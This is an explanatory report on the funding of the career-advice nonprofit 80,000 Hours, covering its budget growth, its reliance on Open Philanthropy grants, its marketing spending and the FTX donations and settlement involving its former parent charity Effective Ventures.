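# How 80,000 Hours Is Funded: Open Philanthropy and Other Donors

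## What 80,000 Hours does, who its donors are and how its budget grew

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started it in Oxford in 2011. Its name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life. It came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. It now focuses mostly on artificial intelligence, concentrating on the gravest dangers from advanced AI, such as systems that seek power or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. It considers these the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026).

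80,000 Hours has a website, a podcast and YouTube documentaries that are open to anyone. It also runs a job board, suggests candidates to employers through a headhunting service, and advises people one-to-one. Users pay for none of this. Writers have to be paid before anyone reads their work, but each extra reader or viewer costs almost nothing, so charging for articles would drive people away while saving hardly any money. One-to-one advice takes up an adviser's time with every call, and 80,000 Hours did once charge for it. 80,000 Hours (2015) reported about £2,100 from coaching in the first part of that year, when it planned to spend £209,000. If the advice works, the main beneficiary is usually someone other than the person who received it, which is another reason not to rely on fees. Donors cover the costs instead, and 80,000 Hours tells them that their generosity lets it charge nothing.

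The biggest donor by far is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's staff assess and recommend grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of them. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) put the couple's commitments to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell at $4.5 billion over three years. 80,000 Hours' spending in 2024 was equal to about 0.25% of that sum.

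Effective Ventures is a pair of charities, one British and one American, formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism. Until 1 April 2025, 80,000 Hours was legally one of their projects, so a gift to 80,000 Hours was a gift to Effective Ventures earmarked for that project. Effective Ventures also relied on Open Philanthropy. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) shows £7.1 million from Open Philanthropy in the year to June 2025, out of £11.2 million in grants and donations.

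### The years before 2017

80,000 Hours had about £30,000 in the bank in August 2013, enough for two months. Its *Finance Report* for that summer puts the total raised since the founding at £110,000. Over the year to June 2013, about 45% of spending went on staff pay and another 40% on living and housing expenses for interns, who stayed in houses the charity rented. The average cost of a full-time team member, interns and office included, was under £11,000 a year.

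Individuals paid for nearly all of it. 80,000 Hours (2014) named its largest donor as Matt Wage, a trading-firm analyst and former coaching client, who had given £70,000 in 18 months. That is close to a quarter of the £301,000 it had received by then, and it told readers that there was "room to become less reliant" on Wage and on effective altruists generally. (Worry about leaning on one donor is older than the Open Philanthropy grants, then, though the sums were smaller.) A year later the list of key donors included:

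- Fred Mulder, an art dealer, with £90,000 over three years;
- Luke Ding, a former hedge fund manager, with £30,000 in the last year;
- Alexander Gordon-Brown, another trading-firm analyst, with £28,000 in a year;
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with £12,500 a year.

About 30% of all donations up to April 2015, roughly £130,000, came from people who had used the service. One career path that 80,000 Hours discussed was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, so it isn't surprising that some users donated to the organisation.

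The 2015 report gives the previous year's income as £236,000 in the text but £202,584 in the table. The lower figure fits the $0.33 million that 80,000 Hours now gives for 2014. Either way, 80,000 Hours received far more than the £119,000 it spent.

Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley startup accelerator, took 80,000 Hours into its summer 2015 batch, but sources disagree on how much it donated. 80,000 Hours' *What's it like being a nonprofit in Y Combinator?* (2015) gives the terms as a $100,000 donation, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Silicon Valley Incubator Favors Nonprofits With Sustainable Funding* gives the same sum as standard. 80,000 Hours' current donor page, *Our donors*, puts the gift at $50,000. The smaller figure is probably what 80,000 Hours received, because the same page lists Y Combinator among donors of £25,000 to £50,000. At 2015 exchange rates, $50,000 was a little over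 £30,000, while $100,000 was about £65,000, which would have put Y Combinator in the next bracket up.

In an appeal for 2017 funding, 80,000 Hours told donors that its main measure of results, career changes weighted by their likely importance, had grown almost 36-fold in three years while its budget had grown 27% a year. Its later accounts imply that the budget grew more like 43% a year in dollars, which is still much slower than the growth in weighted career changes. Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that 80,000 Hours had raised about $1 million in the twelve months to February 2017, roughly double what it spent in 2016.

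These figures exclude gifts in kind, such as the $40,000 a month of free search advertising that 80,000 Hours was getting from Google (80,000 Hours, 2016). At face value, that is $480,000 a year, slightly more than its total cash spending in 2016. But the face value overstates what the advertising was worth, because 80,000 Hours could use the credit only on search terms priced at up to $2.

### Growth since then

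80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* page, last updated in June 2025, gives the yearly figures below in millions of dollars. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Year | Spending | Income | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Income minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.7 | +0.01 |
| 2013 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 2.8 | +0.08 |
| 2014 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 2.6 | +0.10 |
| 2015 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 3.8 | +0.08 |
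| 2016 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 5.2 | −0.01 |
| 2017 | 0.73 | 2.03 | 6.7 | +1.30 |
| 2018 | 1.16 | 1.63 | 8.9 | +0.47 |
| 2019 | 2.39 | 7.18 | 11.8 | +4.79 |
| 2020 | 3.15 | 5.21 | 13.8 | +2.06 |
| 2021 | 3.41 | 1.21 | 14.5 | −2.20 |
| 2022 | 6.66 | 4.72 | 20.7 | −1.94 |
| 2023 | 9.06 | 17.80 | 28.0 | +8.74 |
| 2024 | 10.38 | 12.74 | 31.0 | +2.36 |

The early rows are approximate. 80,000 Hours has changed how it converts pounds to dollars and isn't sure what rates it used before 2017. In 2024, it also raised the 2019 income figure by $2 million after finding that it had left out a donation received through its parent.

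From 2016 to 2024, spending rose about 22-fold, an average of 47% a year. Staff numbers rose only sixfold, so spending per staff member went from roughly $90,000 to $335,000. Higher advertising spending explains a good part of that increase, and higher pay explains another part. The 2015 budget included £1,680 for advertising and the website together. The highest salary that year was £28,500, and two of the three staff members had chosen to forgo 40% of their latest pay rise.

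80,000 Hours' income varies much more than its spending because one funder supplies so much of it, in large grants. In 2021 it took in $1.21 million and spent $3.41 million. Its donor page lists gifts from Open Philanthropy in every year from 2017 to 2024 except 2021, but 80,000 Hours had saved nearly $7 million over the previous two years. In 2023 it took in $17.80 million, almost twice what it spent. Accounting rules make these swings look bigger, because Effective Ventures recorded a grant as income once it was entitled to the money, even if the grant was for future work. In the project's last nine months inside the parent charity, the 80,000 Hours fund on the British side had an income of minus £18,010, because Effective Ventures deducts its central charges from income. During that time the project drew on £6.1 million already in the fund.

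Over the thirteen years, the surpluses add up to about $15.8 million, or some 18 months of costs at the 2024 rate. At the end of 2022 the running total was only $4.7 million, about half of what 80,000 Hours spent in 2023, which suggests that reserves were low. The running total is a rough proxy for reserves, since it excludes currency movements and any donations that 80,000 Hours later had to return. In 2014 its policy was to aim for twelve months of reserves and to avoid any expansion below six.

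### What the money buys

80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million in 2024, including $4.69 million (45%) on staff and $2.83 million (27%) on marketing. It spent another $0.79 million on rent and offices and $0.29 million on contractors. Most of the rest is listed under other non-personnel costs. 80,000 Hours often fundraises for its "general budget", which it defines as everything except paid marketing and grantmaking. For 2024, that comes to about $7.5 million.

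80,000 Hours spent less than its 2024 budget of $12.57 million, and over half of the underspend was in staff costs, so a lack of money doesn't seem to have limited it that year. This fits the organisation's reply to a reader of Koehler (2026), a post advertising eight vacancies, who asked why 80,000 Hours had stayed so small for so long. The organisation attributed its slow growth to taking a "hire slowly, have a high bar" philosophy too far and to several changes of chief executive, and said the slow growth was probably a mistake.

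Whether the marketing worked is less clear. The *80,000 Hours review* (2025) reports that the marketing team cut back on paid digital adverts and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of its impact. According to the review, the hours people spent with the content grew by 30% from 2022 to 2024, while spending grew by 56% over the same period. The videos then became popular, and by the time of the review, people had already spent more than twice as many hours with the content in 2025 as in all of 2024.

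The budget for 2025 was $10.43 million, almost exactly what 80,000 Hours had spent the year before. The accounts page has no actual spending for 2025 and no budget for 2026. The regulator's files don't help yet either: as of May 2026 the Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns* page listed the new 80,000 Hours Foundation as too recently registered to owe any accounts. Costs have very likely gone up. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 announced that the organisation had reached 50 primary staff, of whom 15 work in operations and 12 in career services, and the posts that Koehler advertised in May 2026 pay between $90,000 and $253,000 a year. (The 50 is a count of heads, while the 31 for 2024 is full-time equivalents and includes hours lent by Effective Ventures, so the jump is not quite as steep as it looks.)

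### The donors

80,000 Hours publishes the names of donors who have given more than £25,000 in total, sorted into brackets. It doesn't publish the amounts.

| Total given | Donors |
|---|---|
| Over £20 million | Coefficient Giving |
| £1 million to £2 million | One anonymous donor |
| £400,000 to £1 million | Laidir Foundation; 80,000 Hours staff; EA Infrastructure Fund; Luke Ding; Ben Delo; several anonymous donors |
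| £100,000 to £400,000 | Jaan Tallinn; Giving What We Can supporters; The Casey & Family Foundation; Alex Gordon-Brown and Denise Melchin; Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative; Long-Term Future Fund; Sam Bankman-Fried; several anonymous donors |
| £50,000 to £100,000 | Double Up Drive; Founders Pledge members; Alameda Research (Bankman-Fried's trading firm); Kit Harris; Frederick Mulder Foundation; several anonymous donors |
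| £25,000 to £50,000 | Effektiv Spenden supporters; Mark Barnes; Tim Reynolds; Patrick Brinich-Langlois; Y Combinator; several anonymous donors |

Staff appear among the donors because they have given up part of their salaries every year since 2017, and 80,000 Hours counts the forgone pay as a donation. Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge a share of their income to charity, so its entry represents many smaller donors.

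The EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund collect money from donors and pass it on as grants. Both belong to EA Funds, which, like Giving What We Can, was a project of Effective Ventures. So some of what looks like outside support came from within the same group of charities, which got much of its own money from Open Philanthropy. The number of names therefore overstates the number of independent sources, though a list of brackets can't show how much Open Philanthropy money, if any, reached 80,000 Hours this way.

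The list also excludes gifts below £25,000. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, and Julia Wise, a social worker, were key donors in 2015 with £20,000 over three years, which would be too little to appear on it. "Over £20 million" has no upper limit, so it could mean £21 million or £40 million.

80,000 Hours had received around £30.9 million by May 2024, according to an earlier copy of its *Our donors* page, and about £45 million by January 2026, an increase of £14 million in twenty months. If every named donor below the top bracket, and the anonymous donor in the second, gave the most their bracket allows, together they gave £10.6 million. The other anonymous donors added at most £4.7 million, if "several" means three people each time. That would leave about £30 million of the £45 million, or two thirds, from Coefficient Giving and everyone who gave less than £25,000. If the donors in these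 brackets instead gave the least their brackets allow, the remainder would be £39 million, or 87%.

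## The Open Philanthropy grants from 2017 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's first grant to 80,000 Hours was $1,125,000 for general support, more than twice what 80,000 Hours had spent in 2016. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support* gives the award date as March 2017. 80,000 Hours planned to hire up to four junior people, raise salaries by about 30% and advertise more. The advertising money was $125,000 for the first year and, if that year's results were good, about $375,000 for the second.

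Nick Beckstead investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. He had followed 80,000 Hours for several years, and he spot-checked its records and talked to its chief executive. He concluded that it had a good record of getting people to change their career plans. His doubts were mostly about how it described that record. Some of its documents seemed "salesy" and claimed more credit than Open Philanthropy thought reasonable, partly by understating what the rest of the effective altruism community had contributed. Many of the biggest successes also seemed to have come from personal networking, which is hard to scale up with more money.

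The record consisted of "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". 80,000 Hours counted a plan change when someone told it that they had switched career path because of its advice and expected to do more good as a result. It scored a change 1 if it was worth about as much as a Giving What We Can pledge, 0.1 if it was worth much less and 10 if it was worth much more. In the year to November 2017, it recorded 728 small changes, 632 medium ones and 50 large ones, for a total of 72.8 + 632 + 500, or about 1,205 points.

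The average cost per point up to the time of the grant was about £472. Beckstead was fairly confident that at least half of the points were meaningful and valuable. That is a weak endorsement of a charity's main statistic, but if a pledge leads to many thousands of pounds in donations, £472 a point could be very good value even after discounting half the points.

Open Philanthropy wrote down five forecasts on 16 December 2016, before making the grant. The outcomes for plan changes and hiring come from 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017).

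| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours claims at least 1,500 points in 2017 | 66% | 1,205 on the old weights, about 2,400 on new ones |
| It claims at least 2,400 points in 2017 | 33% | As above |
| It hires at least two people in 2017 | 60% | Three, by its own count |
| It raises at least $750,000 from others by 1 February 2017 | 70% | About $1 million |
| It raises at least $1.25 million from others by then | 35% | About $1 million |

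The first two forecasts are hard to score because 80,000 Hours changed its scale during 2017, when it decided to give its best plan changes 100 or even 1,000 points. Under the new weights, its total doubled from the year before to 2,400 points, but one person's career change accounted for 1,000 of them. Without that change, the total was about 1,400, short of the number Open Philanthropy had thought 80,000 Hours would probably reach. Because the forecasts were made before the new weights, it is fairest to count both as failed.

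### The 2018 matching rule

The size of the next grant didn't depend on plan changes. In the 2017 write-up, Open Philanthropy said it expected to recommend whichever of these sums was smallest:

- $1.25 million;
- the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017;
- the amount needed to bring its bank balance to $3.75 million.

The second limit worked as a matching offer. As long as the other two limits were higher, each extra dollar from another donor brought a dollar from Open Philanthropy, so a $10,000 donation gave 80,000 Hours $20,000. Under this limit, Open Philanthropy would never give more than the other donors had. The third limit discouraged hoarding, because once 80,000 Hours had more than $2.5 million in the bank, each further dollar it saved would lower the maximum grant by a dollar.

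Open Philanthropy guessed that the rule would produce a grant of between $750,000 and $1.25 million. The actual grant was $510,000, which Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2018)* dates to February 2018. Open Philanthropy explained only that the second limit had turned out to be the smallest. The third limit would have allowed a grant of about $2.4 million, since 80,000 Hours expected to end 2017 with about $1.37 million in cash.

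80,000 Hours took in $2.03 million in 2017, of which $1.125 million came from Open Philanthropy and about $0.9 million came from other sources. Puzzlingly, matching that $0.9 million would have required a much bigger grant.

The likely explanation is that most of the $0.9 million belonged to the previous fundraising round. 80,000 Hours had set a target of $2.1 million for that round, and it explained that its 2017 income fell slightly short of this because about $100,000 had arrived in December 2016. The round raised enough for it to "not fundraise over 2017". Outside its rounds, it received only about $36,000 a year from small donors and book sales. Matching that would have been pointless, so Open Philanthropy probably matched the next round instead. In December 2017, 80,000 Hours set out to raise $1.02 million and expected Open Philanthropy to cover 33–50% of it. Half of $1.02 million is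 exactly $510,000. (This is an inference from the numbers. Neither organisation's account of the grant makes the link.)

If so, the rule did limit dependence, but partly because 80,000 Hours needed little money. It had budgeted for four new full-time staff but hired more slowly. By the end of November, it had spent under $20,000 on marketing, against $184,000 in its more ambitious budget. It was heading for about 15 months of reserves, and it lowered its target from 12 months to 7 so that donors could use the money elsewhere. Under a matching rule, 80,000 Hours gave up two dollars for every dollar less it asked of other donors.

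### How Open Philanthropy sized the grants of 2019 and 2020

In February 2019, a year later, Open Philanthropy awarded a grant more than nine times as large. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* lists it as $4,795,803 over two years, or about $2.4 million a year, nearly twice the old maximum. The grant also wasn't a one-for-one match. By spring 2019, 80,000 Hours had raised $4.3 million towards that year's target and $2.7 million in commitments towards the next. If those sums include the whole Open Philanthropy grant, other donors had put in about $2.2 million, less than half as much.

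Open Philanthropy had stopped using the matching rule, though it had only ever announced the rule for one renewal. The order in which donors made their decisions also changed. In the 2018 renewal, other donors' gifts determined how much Open Philanthropy gave. 80,000 Hours then held back its December 2018 review until some of its largest donors had replied, and asked everyone else to fill the remaining gap of $400,000. It did the same the following year so that other supporters would know its financial position before it asked them for money (80,000 Hours, 2020). This was more candid than asking early, but a small donor's gift no longer drew in more money from Open Philanthropy. Anything above $400,000 went towards the next year's target, where it might only reduce what Open Philanthropy needed to give.

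Open Philanthropy said that a committee had set the size of the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the process. Staff and trusted outside advisers read material from several organisations and discussed how much more money each could use. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes, so one sceptic could reduce a grant but not veto it. The committee may also have set the 2019 figure, since $4,795,803 looks like the product of averaging, but Good Ventures mentions the committee only in its entry for 2020.

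Open Philanthropy said it wanted a committee because it found it hard to judge the right size for these grants and didn't understand each organisation well enough to provide what it considered sufficient oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. It added that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations went deeper than they did. This should have worried anyone who gave to 80,000 Hours on the assumption that Open Philanthropy had checked it thoroughly. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and handed its work to two grantmaking teams.

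80,000 Hours' growth plans were a better argument for the larger grants than its recent results. In its December 2018 review, it proposed growing from about 13 full-time staff to 25 over three years, and argued that a two-year commitment would let it make credible promises to the people it hired. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, wrote that the organisation had probably produced fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, which was "disappointing, especially given our higher budget". His leading hypothesis was that rapid audience growth up to 2017 had given it a one-off boost.

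There is no grant for 2021, most likely because 80,000 Hours didn't need one after the large surpluses of 2019 and 2020. In late 2020, Todd was seeking only $1.73 million, in commitments that donors could pay over two years, so that he wouldn't have to fundraise again until December 2022. He expected to get it from donors he was already talking to. Open Philanthropy described its 2022 general support grant as following its support of February 2020, so the gap isn't a missing record.

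### The published grants and their share of income

Open Philanthropy's list has 13 entries, which add up to $39.4 million. Of this, $28.8 million was for general support and $10.6 million for marketing.

| Award | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | General support | $1,125,000 |
| February 2018 | General support | $510,000 |
| February 2019 | General support | $4,795,803 |
| February 2020 | General support | $3,457,284 |
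| 2022 | General support | $1,250,000 |
| June 2022 | Marketing | $3,000,000 |
| 2023 | General support | $1,200,000 |
| 2023 | Marketing | $2,492,000 |
| May 2023 | General support | $5,575,238 |
| October 2023 | General support | $4,250,000 |
| October 2023 | Marketing | $2,400,000 |
| October 2024 | General support | $6,600,000 |
| February 2025 | Marketing | $2,700,000 |

The $4.25 million of October 2023 was two grants that Open Philanthropy listed together, so the full count is 14. Open Philanthropy described the two in three sentences and gave no reason for the amount. In 2017, it had published its reasons, doubts and forecasts for a grant about a quarter of that size.

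The size of the 2020 grant is uncertain. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* puts it at $2,893,125, which is $564,159 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. Good Ventures may have recorded only the part it first expected to pay. Open Philanthropy had planned a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, and had told a few grantees that some of their money would come from him. It abandoned the plan after he faced legal charges, and Moskovitz and Tuna paid the full amount. Open Philanthropy didn't name the grantees, so this explanation is a guess.

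Dividing each year's grants by 80,000 Hours' income for that year gives a rough idea of its dependence on Open Philanthropy.

| Year | Grants awarded ($ million) | Share of that year's income |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.13 | 55% |
| 2018 | 0.51 | 31% |
| 2019 | 4.80 | 67% |
| 2020 | 3.46 | 66% |
| 2021 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 4.25 | 90% |
| 2023 | 15.92 | 89% |
| 2024 | 6.60 | 52% |
| 2017–2024 | 36.66 | 70% |

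The single-year figures are unreliable because 80,000 Hours doesn't always record a grant as income in the year Open Philanthropy awarded it. The 2019 grant covered two years, but if it were split evenly between 2019 and 2020, the Open Philanthropy money for 2020 would exceed 80,000 Hours' whole income that year. Corrections to the accounts also change the figures. Before 80,000 Hours added the missing $2 million to its 2019 income, Open Philanthropy's share for that year would have been 93%.

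The 52% for 2024 may be too low. It implies that other sources supplied $6.1 million that year, but the named donors who gave in 2024, such as the Laidir Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, gave at most about £2.9 million ($3.6 million) between them over all years, judging by their brackets on the donor page. Anonymous donors could have made up the difference, or some of the 2024 income may be money that Open Philanthropy awarded in 2023.

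Adding several years together removes much of this noise. Open Philanthropy's grants equalled 57% of income from 2017 to 2021 and 76% from 2022 to 2024, so dependence rose as the budget grew. The reliance looks heavier still when the grants are compared with spending. From 2017 to 2024, 80,000 Hours spent $36.9 million, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy awarded. Income from all other sources was about $15.9 million, close to the $15.6 million in surpluses over the same years. Money is fungible, but in effect Open Philanthropy's grants were enough to run 80,000 Hours, and the rest of its income was enough to build its reserves.

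### What happened to the marketing money

The $3 million grant of June 2022 was the first restricted to marketing and advertising, according to Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)* and the list of earlier awards. Two more marketing grants followed in 2023. From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and on paying YouTube creators to promote it. It also gave away books, including more than 45,000 in 2023.

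The *80,000 Hours review* shows that newsletter subscribers rose from about 171,000 at the end of 2021 to 563,000 at the end of 2024, while yearly applications for one-to-one advice rose from 2,193 to 9,444. Despite the increase in applications, there were slightly fewer advice calls in 2024 than in 2022. The number of calls is a poor test of the adverts, though, because it also depends on how many advisers 80,000 Hours has and whom it accepts.

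In the second quarter of 2025, 80,000 Hours analysed the effect of its marketing. The campaigns had on average met or exceeded its expectations, but attracting especially promising users through adverts cost more than it wanted. It decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, but kept the book giveaway. It moved its effort towards videos and other content that people find without paid promotion.

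Open Philanthropy anticipated this problem in 2017. When it planned its follow-up to the first grant, it wanted evidence that marketing had increased newsletter subscriptions, workshop attendance or, "ideally, plan changes". Subscriptions are cheap to buy and easy to count, but it takes much longer to find out whether a subscriber will change career. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that people took about two years on average between first using the website and reporting a large plan change. A marketing team can therefore hit its targets for a couple of years before anyone knows whether the money was well spent. 80,000 Hours did check whether its marketing money was well spent, and published the results even though they were unflattering.

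The last marketing grant, of $2.7 million, came just before that analysis. It was close to the $2.83 million that 80,000 Hours had budgeted for marketing in 2025. At the new rate of spending, it would last more than two and a half years. The money is restricted, so 80,000 Hours can't simply move it into salaries or rent. The review doesn't mention what would happen to any unspent part.

### Gifts after February 2025

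The list that Open Philanthropy published under its old name ends with that grant, but 80,000 Hours' donor page shows gifts from Coefficient Giving in both 2025 and 2026. The marketing grant could account for the 2025 gift, but nothing on the list matches the 2026 gift.

80,000 Hours received about £14 million between May 2024 and January 2026. The grants of October 2024 and February 2025 were worth a little over £7 million at the exchange rates of the time, which leaves almost £7 million from other donors and any unlisted Coefficient Giving grants. Other donors certainly gave some of that, so any unlisted grants up to January 2026 probably came to well under £7 million. In its mid-2025 review, 80,000 Hours said it wasn't fundraising.

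## Donations from Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX collapse and the repayment

Sam Bankman-Fried, a trader and effective altruist, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later. His ties to 80,000 Hours began before he founded FTX. His own gifts are easy to confuse with those of his companies.

| Donor | Years | Amount | Recipient | Repaid? |
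|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Before 2017 | £100,000–400,000 | 80,000 Hours | No sign of it |
| Alameda Research | 2018 and 2019 | £50,000–100,000 | 80,000 Hours | No sign of it |
| FTX and the FTX Foundation | 2022 | $26,786,503 | Effective Ventures, for various projects | In full |

The 80,000 Hours donor page lists the amounts from Bankman-Fried and Alameda as ranges. Bankman-Fried made his personal gifts before he started Alameda or FTX. Together, he and Alameda gave at most £500,000, or about 1% of all the donations 80,000 Hours had received by January 2026.

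The FTX money of 2022 was at least 40 times as large, but it went to Effective Ventures for its various projects, so 80,000 Hours may not have received any of it.

### Was any of the 2022 money for 80,000 Hours?

80,000 Hours' donor page doesn't list FTX or the FTX Foundation, but it does include anonymous donors. The British charity's audited accounts don't break down 80,000 Hours' income by donor. The FTX Future Fund published its grants, but its first public update left out the FTX Foundation's other giving, so a list of Future Fund grants wouldn't show any money the foundation gave 80,000 Hours outside the fund. None of these sources gives a figure for FTX funding of 80,000 Hours.

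In a thread Habryka started on the Effective Altruism Forum about the American charity's settlement, a commenter used the court papers to summarise what the money was intended for. Most of it was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, which advises large donors. About $750,000 each was for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can, and $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for school students. The summary doesn't mention 80,000 Hours, but it was brief and didn't cover the British charity's smaller share.

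Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) shows which British funds went into deficit after FTX money failed to arrive or had to be frozen. The Atlas Fellowship was short by £1.4 million. Project Solve, which worked with young people, lost its only source of funding and closed. 80,000 Hours' fund, by contrast, held £6.1 million on 30 June 2023. About £2 million of this came from a swap in which the Centre for Effective Altruism gave 80,000 Hours money held in Britain and took the same amount from the American charity. The swap didn't change 80,000 Hours' total funds, but it put more of them in the country where it did most of its spending.

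80,000 Hours probably received little or nothing from FTX in 2022, unless its accounts leave out money that it later had to return. The best evidence is probably its income that year, which was $4.72 million. Open Philanthropy awarded it $4.25 million in 2022, which leaves about $0.5 million from everyone else, including several named donors.

### How 80,000 Hours had promoted Bankman-Fried

80,000 Hours' connection to Bankman-Fried was mostly not financial. It had encouraged him to earn to give and later cited him as a success. In April 2022, it released a podcast interview with him that ran for more than three hours. It also recommended the Future Fund to its readers as a place to work or apply for funding.

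Within two weeks of FTX's bankruptcy, 80,000 Hours published a statement, *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022). In it, the organisation admitted that it had celebrated Bankman-Fried's apparent success and held him up as a positive example. It condemned any immoral or illegal acts, but said it didn't yet know whether anyone had broken the law. It then began to remove passages that presented him as a model. On 30 November, it announced that it had also taken down its links to the Future Fund.

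It left some pages up for transparency, including a post about the growth of effective altruism in 2021. It also kept the interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022), available. According to its show notes, the host, Rob Wiblin, recorded a new introduction on 1 December. This seems a reasonable compromise, since deleting everything would have hidden 80,000 Hours' own part in building Bankman-Fried's reputation.

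In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours said it regretted having held Bankman-Fried up as an example. It said it was changing parts of its advice in response and planned to hire a senior researcher to improve that advice.

On the donor page, a footnote beside Bankman-Fried's name links to the 2022 statement. The statement contains an apology for the publicity but doesn't discuss his donations or what became of them.

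### The settlement with the FTX estate

When an insolvent company gives money away, its creditors bear the cost. US bankruptcy law therefore allows the people winding up a failed company, known as its estate, to claw back recent gifts, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. It can be enough to show that the company was insolvent when it made the gift and got nothing of similar value in return.

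Effective Ventures announced in late 2023 that its two charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was $4,246,503, and the American charity owed the rest. FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge on 14 November to approve its deal with the American charity (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*).

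The British charity probably repaid its FTX Foundation donations in full, although its accounts appear to show a shortfall. They list donations of £1,478,708 in one year and £2,766,546 in the next, for a total of £4,245,254, but put the cost of the settlement at only £3,340,021. The settlement figure is the sterling value of the $4,246,503 repaid, and the donations add up to almost exactly that number of dollars. Most likely, someone recorded the donations in the accounts as pounds when the amounts were in dollars.

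Effective Ventures said that all the money for the settlements came either from FTX or from donors who knew of and supported this use. The British charity paid with FTX money it had set aside after the collapse, so any money from other donors probably went towards the American share. Effective Ventures didn't name those donors. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost, but nothing published confirms this. While the American deal was awaiting approval, Effective Ventures also promised not to use new donations, or money that donors other than FTX had already given to a specific project. By that account, none of the money those donors had given to 80,000 Hours went towards the settlement.

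The announced total covers 2022 only. The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, and according to the commenters in Habryka's thread, the estate in effect gave up on that money in exchange for all of the 2022 money. One of them thought the estate would have struggled to recover the 2018 gifts, partly because they were more than four years old when FTX went bankrupt and partly because it would be harder to show that Alameda was already insolvent in 2018. (The commenter was relying on memory for the four-year limit, but many US states do set the limit there.)

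The published figures don't show whether Alameda's gifts to 80,000 Hours were part of the $2.7 million. The estate probably can't reclaim them in any case, because the British charity's settlement released the charity from all possible claims by the estate, and Effective Ventures expected the two deals to end the matter permanently. Bankman-Fried's personal gifts came from neither company. 80,000 Hours could still have chosen to give up either sum, but it hasn't announced doing so.

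Effective Ventures was one of many charities in this position. A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that FTX companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. By then, the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. If that total includes Effective Ventures' payment, the payment made up more than a third of it. The estate's lawyers had decided the smallest gifts weren't worth pursuing.

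Another cryptocurrency donor, Ben Delo, probably gave 80,000 Hours more than Bankman-Fried and Alameda combined, judging by his bracket on the donor page. All his gifts came before 2020, the year US prosecutors charged him with failing to maintain proper anti-money-laundering controls at his exchange, BitMEX. He pleaded guilty in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. BitMEX didn't collapse, so no bankruptcy estate could ask for his donations back. The donor page refers readers to a statement about him by the Centre for Effective Altruism.

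### What the investigations found

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud, including trustees, employees and the leaders of sponsored projects such as 80,000 Hours.

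Effective Ventures didn't publish the details, explaining that doing so could expose things people had said in confidence and waive its legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers from disclosure. These are ordinary reasons, but outsiders have only Effective Ventures' own summary of the findings. The finding is also narrow, because someone could have not known that FTX was stealing from customers and still have heard other worrying things about how Bankman-Fried did business. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of crime wasn't the only concern.

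The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, ran its own inquiry into the British charity and published its findings in *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The charity had reported the problem eight days after FTX's bankruptcy. It froze the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money it held, and obtained a defence from the National Crime Agency that allowed it to handle money it suspected was criminal. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently.

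The Commission was more critical of how the charity had operated before the collapse. Two trustees had roles in FTX's philanthropy, yet the charity didn't require trustees to declare possible conflicts of interest on joining until October 2022. It had financial procedures but didn't always follow them, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. But its inquiry was about how the trustees managed the charity and its money, so it doesn't substitute for the unpublished Mintz report.

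### Effects on 80,000 Hours' leadership and plans

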